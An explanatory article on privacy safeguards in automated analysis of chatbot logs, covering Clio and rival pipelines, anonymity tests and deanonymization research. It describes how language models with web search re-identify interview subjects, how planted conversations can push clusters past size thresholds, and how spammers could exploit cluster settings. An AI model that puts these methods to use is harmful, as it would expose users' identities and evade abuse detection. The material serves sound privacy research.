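# Privacy protection in automated analysis of chatbot conversation logs

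## What conversation-log analysis exposes and what counts as a privacy failure

Companies that run AI chatbots study how people use them by having a language model read large samples of conversations and report only grouped results, such as the share of conversations about software. In principle, analysts never see the conversations themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built such pipelines and published findings from them. Whether a pipeline protects chatbot users depends on what counts as a privacy failure, which includes much more than a name appearing in the report.

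### What a log holds, and why companies read it

A conversation log contains everything the user typed and everything the chatbot replied, usually alongside an account identifier and the time of each message. People explain their circumstances to get a better answer, so the text tends to reveal far more about them than a search query would. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced Anthropic's analysis system of that name as a response to this difficulty: users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, while the company needs to know how people are using its product. (Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights by August 2026, though outside researchers still call it Clio.)

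The companies analyze conversation logs partly for economic research. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Clio to sort over four million Claude conversations by occupational task, and found that software development and writing made up nearly half of all usage. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar analysis by Google's economists of about 14.7 million interactions from two weeks of April 2026. The companies also analyze logs for safety. Anthropic's staff used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating search-engine spam on the free version of Claude. Nobody can see this kind of coordination in a single conversation.

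Human reviewers could not read conversation logs at the necessary scale, because users send millions of messages a day. Tamkin and colleagues add that the material would be repetitive and sometimes distressing to review. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost them about $49.

### Names and everything else that identifies

In an invented conversation, Ruth Calloway tells a chatbot that she is 58, lives in the harbour town of Pellam, keeps the books at the town's boatyard, and learned in March that she has Parkinson's disease. She wants help telling her employer and pastes in a draft email that ends with her name and phone number.

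The name and phone number are personally identifiable information (PII), details that identify someone without further information. Software can find many of them because they have a recognisable form. Her age, town and employer are quasi-identifiers. Plenty of people are 58, thousands live in Pellam and perhaps a dozen work at the boatyard, but probably only one person fits all three. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) formally defines a quasi-identifier as a set of non-sensitive attributes that someone can link with external data to identify at least one person uniquely. The diagnosis is the sensitive attribute, the information Ruth wants to control.

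Deleting Ruth's name and number still leaves a description of a 58-year-old boatyard bookkeeper in Pellam with Parkinson's, whom anyone in the town could identify. A sensitive detail can also help identify someone. A neighbour who already knows about the diagnosis can use it to recognise Ruth, and then learn that she has been hiding it from her employer. Conversations don't have columns that someone can mark in advance as sensitive or harmless, as a hospital database does.

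Computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed a quarter of a century ago that people can be identified from databases thought to be anonymous. An insurance body in Massachusetts had given researchers what it believed were anonymous medical records of state employees. Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-anonymity* that she bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars, matched it to the records by ZIP code, birth date and gender, and identified the state governor's medical records. Her *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) explains why this works. Two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters. She estimated that those three attributes probably single out 87% of Americans, or 53% if the town replaces the ZIP code.

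Identifying people from free text used to take patient human work. Language models with web search have made it much easier, and the best evidence comes from a dataset of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. An AI had interviewed professionals about how they use AI, and Anthropic had removed their names. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific published works, using ordinary models and a few prompts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) used a different pipeline on 33 scientists' interviews and matched nine, though Lermen and colleagues had to verify the matches by hand and are unsure of the true rate. Scientists who describe their own papers are easy to identify, but the rate was lower across the full dataset. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the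 search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. They then removed the names and asked 15 configurations of commercial and open models to identify each speaker.

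- The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews.
- Three models managed 15% to 28% with no web search at all, from what they had absorbed in training.
- When the six strongest configurations with search expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker can simply throw away the weak guesses.
- Masking every named entity helped less than one would hope. At least one model still identified 85.3% of a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify before the masking.

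These percentages probably overstate the danger to someone like Ruth. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence, and the last figure covers only transcripts already known to be vulnerable. The 3.4% from real interviews seems a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals, although those people were answering questions about work and had no reason to mention an illness. All of these attacks had access to the whole transcript. The pipelines discussed here publish only summaries of groups, which are much harder to attack, so the results are mainly a reason not to rely on name removal alone.

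### Four ways to fail

A pipeline can expose people without printing anyone's name. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes four harms, and Ruth's conversation can illustrate each.

- Identity linkage means connecting a specific person to their use of the chatbot or to something they discussed with it. Ruth's manager reads a published summary and recognises the bookkeeper.
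- Attribute disclosure means learning a sensitive, non-public fact about an identifiable person, even one that the data never states. If the summary mentions a boatyard bookkeeper asking about tremors and the drug levodopa, the word "Parkinson's" is unnecessary.
- Small-group disclosure attaches a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group. A summary about boatyard workers in Pellam who ask about solvent poisoning exposes a dozen people at once.
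- Organisational disclosure links an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, as when the summary reveals that the boatyard is preparing to close. Anthropic regards this as a matter of commercial confidentiality more than personal privacy, but counts it as a failure anyway.

Tamkin and colleagues had defined private information just as broadly for Clio in 2024; their definition covers details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

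Revealing facts about a large population does not count as a privacy failure. A report that many people ask chatbots about Parkinson's disease covers a sensitive subject, but it doesn't harm Ruth because nobody can tell from it whether she is one of them.

### Testing for anonymity

Regulators have tried to turn these intuitions into tests. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts anonymous data, so much depends on how anonymity is defined. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which update a 2014 opinion. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

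The draft sets three criteria. Data meets No Record Isolation if it contains no combination of attribute values unique to one individual. It meets No Linkage if nobody can match it to information about the same person held elsewhere. The EDPB thinks answers to an opinion survey would probably meet this criterion if they came without demographic details. Data meets No Inference if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from it. A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data and could not have come from general knowledge.

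To check for that dependence, the EDPB suggests producing the results twice, once with the person's records and once without. If the conclusion follows only from the version that includes them, the results relate to that person. (Differential privacy builds on a similar comparison, setting a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output.)

Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but its holder must analyse further whether anyone could really be identified. The EDPB accepts some risk, as long as the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice. The protection must work for every person in the dataset, not just on average.

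The inference criterion matters most for conversation analysis because the companies publish data about groups and no individual records. Group data can still reveal facts about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In another example, a manager sees only the totals from a staff survey, but every member of the team took part and nobody gave a score above three out of five, so the manager knows that each of them is critical of the company.

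*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder". This is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will ask people who might know more. The ICO's examples include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies, and it expects intruders to use tools such as chatbots. A lucky guess does not count as a disclosure, because the intruder needs some degree of certainty. The guidance is under review following a 2025 change in the law.

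The most dangerous intruder for Ruth may be a colleague, who could recognise her from what they already know. The ICO gives the example of an employee who sees an absence statistic and realises that it describes a co-worker on long-term sick leave. Such background knowledge is hard for a company to anticipate because only people who know the user have it. Anthropic now assesses its data releases against both the EDPB's criteria and a version of the ICO's intruder test.

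### Why a large group can still leak

K-anonymity is the oldest formal defence against the linking attack. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other records, so an intruder who knows someone's age and postcode cannot narrow the search to fewer than k rows. Publishers achieve this by blurring values (an age of 31 becomes "30 to 39") or deleting rows. The standard for publishing English health data sets k at five.

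An example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues shows the weakness. A hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table of its patients. Alice saw an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, and she knows his ZIP code and that he is 31. Four rows match those details, and all four patients have cancer, so Alice learns that Bob has cancer even though she cannot tell which row is his.

This can happen often. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and each record's sensitive attribute takes one of three equally likely values at random. The chance that all five records in a group share a value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or one in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then have a single value, exposing about 740 people. Even in a mixed group, an intruder with background knowledge can narrow down a person's value by ruling out some of the others. The paper's remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain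 a good spread of sensitive values.

That remedy does not carry over to conversation analysis. Systems such as Clio group conversations into clusters whose summaries are similar in meaning, so the members of a cluster share a topic by design. If the topic is living with Parkinson's, anyone who knows that Ruth is in the cluster knows what she asked about, regardless of the cluster's size. Her privacy depends on nobody being able to tell that she is in it. A large cluster helps hide her only if its description leaves out the boatyard, the town and anything else that would identify her.

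### Three questions inside the word "private"

Companies call these pipelines "privacy-preserving", a phrase that runs together three different matters.

Clio's analysts work from clusters, but the raw text of the conversations remains on Anthropic's servers. The EDPB holds that the same information can be anonymous for one party and personal data for another, so a harmless public report does not change the status of the logs behind it.

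Keeping personal details out of the published output is separate from keeping employees out of the logs. A company could block every employee from reading its logs and still publish a summary that describes Ruth, or it could publish only bland totals while its staff browsed conversations freely.

Some privacy protections have been formally proved, while others have only been tested. Tamkin and colleagues say that differential privacy and k-anonymity are hard to apply to a system that writes detailed descriptions, so they layered several imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got through. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) calls this approach heuristic and contrasts it with Urania, a system from Google researchers that has a formal guarantee. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that testers might not think of,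 but a proof about the output does not settle who can read the logs.

Annamalai and colleagues put the main systems of all four companies in the heuristic group. The protections differ considerably:

| System | What happens to the text | What comes out | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Clio | A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit private details | Descriptions of clusters that reach a minimum number of accounts and conversations, after a model has removed any that still contain private information | Tamkin and colleagues |
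| OpenAI: classifier pipeline | A tool removes PII, then five model-based classifiers assign predefined labels | Results aggregated across 100 users | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Microsoft: Copilot health analysis | Software scrubs the transcripts, then a model summarises them without reproducing the user's words | Clusters that a model forms and names | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Google: ATLAS | Filters remove PII, unlinked identifiers replace those in the logs, and a model summarises each conversation and then each cluster | Clusters of at least 10 users, in a dataset open only to a small team | Iscenko and colleagues |

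## Summarising each conversation without identifying details

Clio first uses a small, cheap language model to read each conversation and answer a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Later steps group these answers and describe the groups without going back to the conversations, so the published descriptions can include only details that the model kept in its answers.

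### Three kinds of question

Tamkin and colleagues use the word "facet" for each attribute that Clio records about a conversation. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, without a model. For categorical facets, a model picks from a limited range of answers, such as the language of the conversation or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning it is from a safety perspective. For open-ended facets, the model writes a summary in its own words of what the user requested or what task the chatbot had to perform. One run can collect several facets for each conversation, so analysts can compare how tasks differ between languages.

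Only the open-ended facets come with an instruction to protect privacy, presumably because a rating from 1 to 5 can't contain a phone number. Short answers can still help to identify people, though. If very few users write in a language, recording it narrows down who the user could be, much as naming a small town would. No instruction to the model can change that, so protecting these users requires withholding small groups later.

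The wording of the question also matters. By 2026 outside researchers were writing questions for Clio, and Anthropic warned them that the model will make a judgment about every conversation if the question requires one. In Anthropic's example, a facet covers users' attitudes to running, and the model might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. Anthropic describes this as an accuracy problem, but I think it is also a privacy problem, because questions about the user, unlike questions about the task, encourage the model to guess at traits the user never mentioned.

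### The prompt

Tamkin and colleagues published the full prompt in 2024, and Anthropic describes the 2026 prompts as substantially the same. A program first puts the transcript into a standard format. The question follows, with instructions to be descriptive, assume neither good nor bad faith, and not avoid harmful or sensitive subjects, since vague summaries would be useless for spotting misuse.

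For open-ended facets, the prompt also requires the model to leave out personally identifiable information, such as names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses, and to avoid proper nouns. Three sample answers show the expected style: one user wanted help with a trigonometry problem, another had a broken dishwasher, and a third asked how to make anthrax and was refused.

Tamkin and colleagues also wrote the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. These words describe the answer as privacy-preserving. For the request facet, they end with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", so the next word almost has to be a verb. This steers the summary towards describing the task rather than the person.

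The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family. Clio calls it once per conversation, and this step accounts for about $45 of the $49 cost of a run on 100,000 conversations. The estimate assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and summaries of 100. The length limit itself therefore protects privacy, because the summary must leave out about nine-tenths of the text, whether or not it is identifying.

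Ruth Calloway's conversation shows what the wording allows. A good summary would be that she wants help writing an email to tell an employer about a Parkinson's diagnosis. A worse one would be that a 58-year-old boatyard bookkeeper in a small harbour town wants help telling her employer about a Parkinson's diagnosis. The worse summary also contains no name, phone number or named place, and her colleagues would recognise her at once. Age, gender and occupation do not appear in the prompt's list, so only "and so on" could cover them. (Read strictly, the ban on proper nouns covers "Parkinson's" too, but a summary without the word would lose the topic.)

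### One conversation and its summary

Anthropic does not publish Claude users' conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues illustrated the step with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. Researchers collected these by offering free access to OpenAI's models.

In one of them, a player of the Roblox game Jailbreak asks why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online. The player adds, with some sarcasm, that they don't want to hear about skill improvement. The summary describes a request for reasons why "their crew in the game Jailbreak" might want ranked matches against top crews, beyond generic skill improvement. It omits the tone, the spelling, the mention of Roblox and the comparison with times when the top crews are offline. It keeps "Jailbreak", although the prompt forbids proper nouns. "Minecraft" and "England" also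 remain in two of the other examples.

None of these names is harmful, and the first conversation ends up in a group about competitive gaming strategies whose title doesn't include the name of any game. But the model broke one of its simplest rules in three of the six examples the designers chose to print. The name of a small employer could get through in the same way.

The summaries are otherwise accurate. Human reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries correct. Half of the conversations were a random sample, for which the figure was 93%, and safety software had flagged the other half. The usual fault was that the summary of a long conversation on several topics left out some of the requests. The model tended to focus on the more harmful requests, if there were any, which are probably the ones the user would least want recorded. Anthropic estimated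 in May 2026 that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span multiple topics. It also cautions that these accuracy figures, from 2024, apply to facets about a conversation's topic, not to facets such as the user's emotional state.

### Scrubbing tools

The older way to protect text is to keep it and blank out the identifying parts. Scrubbing tools generally combine two methods. Pattern matching looks for strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to mark words that name a person, place or organisation. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool, uses both.

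Presidio would probably remove Ruth's name, her phone number and the word "Pellam". It would leave most of her quasi-identifiers, because words such as "boatyard" aren't names.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often someone could still work out who a text was about after a scrubber had processed it. Developers usually score a scrubber by the share of listed identifiers it removes. The researchers object that this gives a person's gender the same weight as their exact date of birth, which narrows the search far more. For their test, they took rare combinations of real people's attributes from US census data and invented names and addresses to match. A language model then wrote texts containing these details. After each of 12 tools had processed the texts, a second model tried to recover the missing details. A person counted as identified if the second model recovered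 a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other attributes that fewer than five people in the country would be likely to share them.

On average, the attacker identified 44% of people when the identifiers in the texts were in their standard form, and 69% when they were in unusual or disguised forms. Some of the tools were general language models instructed to anonymise the text. These worked better on the unusual forms and did less damage to the rest of the text, but cost more to run.

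Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, repeated the test for Malaysia. Their texts included chatbot conversations and used local identity-card, tax and pension numbers. In Malaysian English, Presidio left 45% of people identifiable. Claude Haiku 4.5 with a masking prompt that Anthropic publishes left 23% and changed less of the text. (OpenAI's Privacy Filter did well on standard identifiers, at 18%, but the figure rose to 59% for unusual ones.)

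The gap was wider in Malay. Presidio left 40% of people identifiable even though it blanked out most of the text. On a measure of wording shared with the original, where 1 means unchanged text, its output scored 0.17, against 0.92 for Claude. This matters for a company with users in many countries, because a scrubber that works well in English may leave people identifiable in other languages while also removing much of the text.

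The evidence on contextual clues is less consistent. Krčo and colleagues found that most tools failed to reduce the risk from attributes that a text only implies, but Chew and colleagues found that Presidio cut it from 35% to 2%. Claude cut it to 7% with the masking prompt and to 1% with a different prompt. The Malaysian texts may have hinted at people's attributes through the names of places and institutions, which Presidio masks. Chew and colleagues had also rewritten 61 of these 100 texts by hand to strengthen the clues, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

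Both teams selected people who were unusually easy to identify, so the percentages are more useful for ranking the tools than for estimating the risk to an average user. Neither team tested two-sentence summaries. The language models in their tests edited the full text, and a summary should leak less because it is shorter.

A scrubber deletes only what it recognises, so it misses identifying details that its designers didn't foresee. A summariser drops most of these because it keeps only what seems relevant to the question, but it tends to keep details that are central to the request, even ones that a scrubber would easily catch.

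Annamalai and colleagues found a clear case of this in their local rebuild of Clio. They wrote 100 chats in which a user asks for an app and supplies a company name and an API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service. The key, a random string of 24 letters and digits, appeared in the summaries of 56 chats. The result is somewhat artificial, because each chat included a demand that the key appear exactly as written, and the summarising model may have followed it. Still, a tool that searches for long random strings would have caught the key easily.

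A pipeline can use both methods, as Microsoft's and Google's do. In Clio, scrubbing first would remove the API key and Ruth's phone number more reliably, but it would do little to hide her age and job.

### How much gets through

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect of the summaries on a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. A second model scored each conversation and summary on a five-point scale. They counted the two lowest scores, which meant the text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, as private. About 10% of the raw conversations (roughly 500) were private, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries (roughly 75). At the same rate, a run on a million conversations would still produce about 15,000 private summaries. Analysts see only descriptions of groups, so these summaries are not yet disclosures, but the later steps have to deal with them.

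Annamalai and colleagues got results that look much worse. They invented 100 patients, taking each one's age, gender, symptoms and disease from a synthetic database of medical records, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a realistic chat for each. In one, someone asks about their 47-year-old father, who has a history of lung cancer and has trouble breathing. They then had small models from four families summarise the chats using Clio's prompt, and counted how many summaries still contained each attribute.

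| Summarising model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |

The same prompt gave very different results depending on the model. Gemma almost always dropped the age, and Qwen almost always kept the symptoms. Claude, the model for which Anthropic wrote the prompt, was the best at leaving out symptoms but not the best at leaving out any other detail. A company that switches summarising models can't assume its old measurements still hold.

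The same model left private information in 1.5% of summaries of ordinary conversations but revealed the patient's gender in 53% of summaries of medical chats, partly because the data differed. Nine in ten of the ordinary conversations contained nothing private, while every medical chat contained all four attributes by design. A fairer comparison counts only the conversations that contained private information. About 10% of the ordinary conversations did, so if we assume that summarising never adds private information to a harmless conversation, about 15% of those private conversations still had private information in their summaries.

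That is still lower than any of Claude's figures in the table, and I think differing definitions of "private" explain most of the remaining gap. Tamkin and colleagues count a text as private even if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. A summary about a 47-year-old man with lung cancer would pass, because many men fit the description. Annamalai and colleagues would count his age, gender and disease as three leaks.

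They defend the stricter count on the grounds that Anthropic calls the whole system privacy-preserving, and that the "and so on" in the prompt implies more than names and addresses. They have a point, since Ruth's colleagues could recognise her from this kind of detail. But it is the combination of attributes that identifies someone, and their table reports each attribute separately, so it doesn't show how many summaries kept enough details together to single anyone out. A disease in a summary is also often just the topic, and an adequate summary of a question about lung cancer has to mention lung cancer.

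The 1.5% rate therefore better indicates how often a summary reveals a name or an employer to a stranger. The higher rates matter more when the reader already knows something about the person, as the attacker does in the attack that Annamalai and colleagues built on these leaks.

Other research suggests that this weakness is not unique to Clio. Hughes, Aletras and Ma (2025), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, found that language models frequently leave PII in their summaries, even when the aim is to protect privacy. Annamalai and colleagues point out that this study used only a simple prompt, so the results may not carry over to a more careful one like Clio's. Hughes and colleagues also found that summaries written by people for the same purpose protected privacy significantly better. It seems that sensitive texts can be summarised without revealing much,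 and that the models could have done better.

A more explicit prompt might close some of the gap. Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one model rewrites a text, another tries to guess personal attributes from the result, and the first rewrites it again to prevent those guesses. This reduced the risk drastically when the models had an exact list of attributes to hide, but worked less well when the list was generic, as it is in Clio's prompt. Anthropic told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content at this step and others. A fuller list could remove Ruth's age and job from her summary with little loss to the research, but her illness would have to stay because she asked about it.

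## Grouping conversations and withholding small groups

Clio next sorts the large set of summaries into groups and writes a short description of each. It discards groups that contain too few people, and a detail from a single summary rarely appears in the description of a large group. Details that many members share are harder to remove.

### From summaries to clusters

Clio first converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. For this, Tamkin and colleagues used a small public model trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. The numbers act as coordinates that place summaries with similar meanings near each other. A request for help telling an employer about Parkinson's disease is close to a request for advice on disclosing multiple sclerosis at work, and far from a trigonometry problem.

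The embedding model receives only the summary, so which conversations count as similar depends on the question the summary was written to answer. Ruth Calloway's conversation is grouped with others about illness and work if the question was about the topic, or with those of people who paste in drafts for correction if it was about how the user writes prompts.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into clusters. Anthropic chooses the number of clusters, k, to suit the size of the dataset. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres, Σ‖x − μ‖², where x is a point and μ is the centre of its cluster.

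K-means assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, including those that fit none of them well. An unusual conversation may join a large, loosely related cluster, where it no longer stands out, or form a tiny cluster with a few similar ones. Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, given that there are no clear boundaries between kinds of conversation.

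Without clear gaps between clusters, their boundaries are partly arbitrary. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that variations in the model's wording can split one topic across several clusters. Chance therefore affects what Clio withholds. For example, Clio might drop forty people's questions about a rare illness in one run because they form a cluster that is too small, but keep them in the next because they join a larger cluster about chronic illness.

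The clusters are nevertheless fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments by hand and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio's clusters matched the right subject for 94% of these, and for at least 92% in every language. This accuracy is good for research but gives Ruth little deniability, because someone who somehow knew that her conversation was in a cluster could be about 97% sure that the description applied to her.

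### Why the number of clusters is secret

Tamkin and colleagues say that k can reach many thousands, but they do not publish the values they use. They withhold them to prevent abuse of Claude, not to protect users' privacy. Clio helps Anthropic catch networks of automated accounts because their similar conversations form their own cluster. A spammer who knew k could estimate how many conversations it takes to form one.

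Grouping n conversations into k clusters gives an average of n/k conversations per cluster. Tamkin and colleagues based their cost estimate on 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters, an average of 100 in each. At that setting, a campaign with 500 conversations in the sample would probably stand out, but k-means would probably put a campaign of ten in a larger cluster of more innocent conversations.

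Keeping k secret does little to protect users' privacy, and Anthropic does not rely on it for that purpose. In its 2026 threat model, which describes the attackers its research releases must withstand, Anthropic assumes that they know everything about how the method works. Anthropic has also published the clusters from three outside studies, so anyone can count them and roughly estimate k for those runs.

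### Minimum sizes

Clio then drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not give either minimum. If a dozen boatyard workers in Pellam asked about solvent poisoning and k-means put their conversations in a separate cluster, Clio would discard it and nobody would read a description of it.

The rule also applies when analysts break a cluster down by other facets, such as language. A cluster of 3,000 job seekers might include only two who wrote in Faroese, so Anthropic withholds any intersection with too few users.

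Clio has to count accounts because it samples conversations, and one heavy user can supply many of them. Suppose Ruth asks Claude about her tremor every evening for three months, and 60 of these conversations end up in the sample. They might well be similar enough to form a cluster. A rule that counted only conversations would not withhold this cluster, and an analyst would read a description of one woman's illness that appeared to cover 60 people.

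The minimum number of conversations excludes additional clusters only if it is higher than the minimum number of accounts, since each conversation belongs to one account. Neither minimum limits how much one account can contribute. A cluster of 100 conversations from 20 accounts could include 81 from one account, which would then dominate the description. Tamkin and colleagues mention no cap that would prevent this.

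Counting accounts can overstate the number of people in a cluster, because someone with five accounts counts five times. Annamalai and colleagues exploit a related weakness by planting conversations to bring a cluster above the threshold.

Sampling also adds some protection. In the 2026 pilot, in which Anthropic ran Clio for outside researchers, each study sampled about 250,000 conversations from a much larger volume of traffic. Fifty accounts in a sampled cluster therefore represent a larger group of users, and an outsider usually can't know whether a particular person's conversation was sampled.

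Other companies publish their minimums, which vary widely. The minimum is 10 users per cluster in Google's ATLAS study and 100 at OpenAI. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only aggregates over more than 200 users. The Bing study has the highest minimum but the least revealing output. It publishes coarse statistics, while ATLAS has a model write a summary of each cluster, though Google restricts the ATLAS dataset to a small team. A written summary can contain many more identifying details than a percentage, so it probably needs the higher minimum.

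Anthropic merges some clusters that fall below its minimums instead of deleting them, so some published clusters combine quite different activities. Merging preserves information, but it can weaken the threshold. If 30 people ask about boatyard accounts and 40 about marina insurance, a merged description that mentions both subjects reveals two groups that Clio would have withheld separately.

Thresholds also hide information Anthropic wants. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic switches the thresholds off for safety investigations, so the minimum sizes described in this section apply only to research.

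### Describing each cluster

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then names and describes each remaining cluster. It costs more per word than the model that summarises conversations, but it runs only once per cluster, so 1,000 clusters cost $3.75.

The model receives 50 summaries chosen at random from the cluster, along with the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to its centre. The second set shows how the cluster differs from its neighbours. The model then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of up to ten words.

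Random selection makes the model less likely to see any one person's details. A given summary has a one-in-two chance of being selected from a cluster of 100 conversations, and a one-in-twenty chance from a cluster of 1,000. The prompt also includes an instruction to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. Even if Ruth's summary mentioned the boatyard and the model read it, the other 49 summaries would not be about boats.

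Other parts of the prompt work against privacy. The instruction to write a description specific to the group and the 50 outside summaries both lead the model to look for distinctive details, which are also the ones that identify people. For example, if the neighbouring clusters are about telling an employer about a pregnancy or a depression diagnosis, a useful description of Ruth's cluster would mention Parkinson's.

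Tamkin and colleagues say that they instruct the model to leave private information out of these descriptions, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction. It may go in the prompt's slot for requirements specific to each facet, though the only example they give of such a requirement is about grammar.

The reviewers judged 99% of the names given to clusters of ordinary conversations to be accurate. Anthropic has since cautioned that names and descriptions tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a cluster, partly because the model is prompted not to shy away from harmful subjects. Ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a reader can tell that someone belongs to such a group, that person loses privacy and is also presented unfairly.

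### Building the hierarchy

A run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to browse as a list, so Clio arranges them in levels, from broad categories down to the original "base" clusters.

1. It embeds the name and description of every cluster and uses k-means to sort the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. The full list might not fit into the model's input.
2. For each neighbourhood, the model proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that topics on a boundary don't get lost or counted twice.
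3. The model merges duplicate proposals from different neighbourhoods.
4. The model assigns each cluster to the parent that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of parents each time so that their order does not bias the choice.
5. The model renames each parent to match the clusters it actually received.

A formula sets the target size of each level:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of clusters at level l, n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and top, and L is the number of levels. The exponent makes each of the L − 1 steps between levels reduce the number of clusters by the same ratio. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the sizes are 1,000, 100 and 10. With four levels, the ratio would be 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.215, and the sizes would be roughly 1,000, 215, 46 and 10.

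In the three-level case, the 1,000 base clusters form 25 neighbourhoods, and the model needs to create about four parents for each neighbourhood to reach the middle level's target of 100. The prompts allow the model to create between half and one and a half times the requested number, so the middle level could have 50 to 150 clusters.

A player's question about ranked matches in the game Jailbreak loses detail at each higher level. The parent of its base cluster covers competitive gaming and the business of sport, and the top category is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", which could include many unrelated topics. The levels do not always get broader, though. A question about modifying Minecraft has a top category with the same name as its base cluster.

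The upper levels of the hierarchy carry little privacy risk, because the model that writes them is given only the names and descriptions of clusters that have already passed the threshold. They also don't protect anyone, because an analyst can open a broad category and read the base clusters inside it. Annamalai and colleagues left the hierarchy out of their rebuild of Clio for much the same reason.

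### Microsoft's version

Microsoft also scrubs, summarises and groups conversations, but it uses a language model to do the grouping. Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *TnT-LLM* and tried it on ten weeks of Bing Copilot conversations. One filter scrubbed personal information such as addresses and phone numbers, and another removed harmful conversations, which left 9,592. A model summarised each conversation in about 20 words. It then drafted a list of categories from a batch of 200 summaries, and checked and revised the list against each later batch before a final review. This produced 10 categories for what users wanted and 25 for the subject. A model then sorted the conversations into these categories.

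Wan and colleagues compared their method with a pipeline much like Clio's, in which k-means formed the clusters and a model named them. Human raters judged Wan and colleagues' method more accurate in most comparisons, especially for users' intentions. K-means did better on subjects, which are easier to identify from the wording. None of the comparisons measured privacy.

The small number of categories probably protects users anyway. Dividing 9,592 conversations among 25 subjects gives an average of 384 per subject, and a label that covers that many conversations can't be very specific. The smallest category could still be far below that average. Clio's clusters are much narrower, so it depends more on an explicit minimum cluster size.

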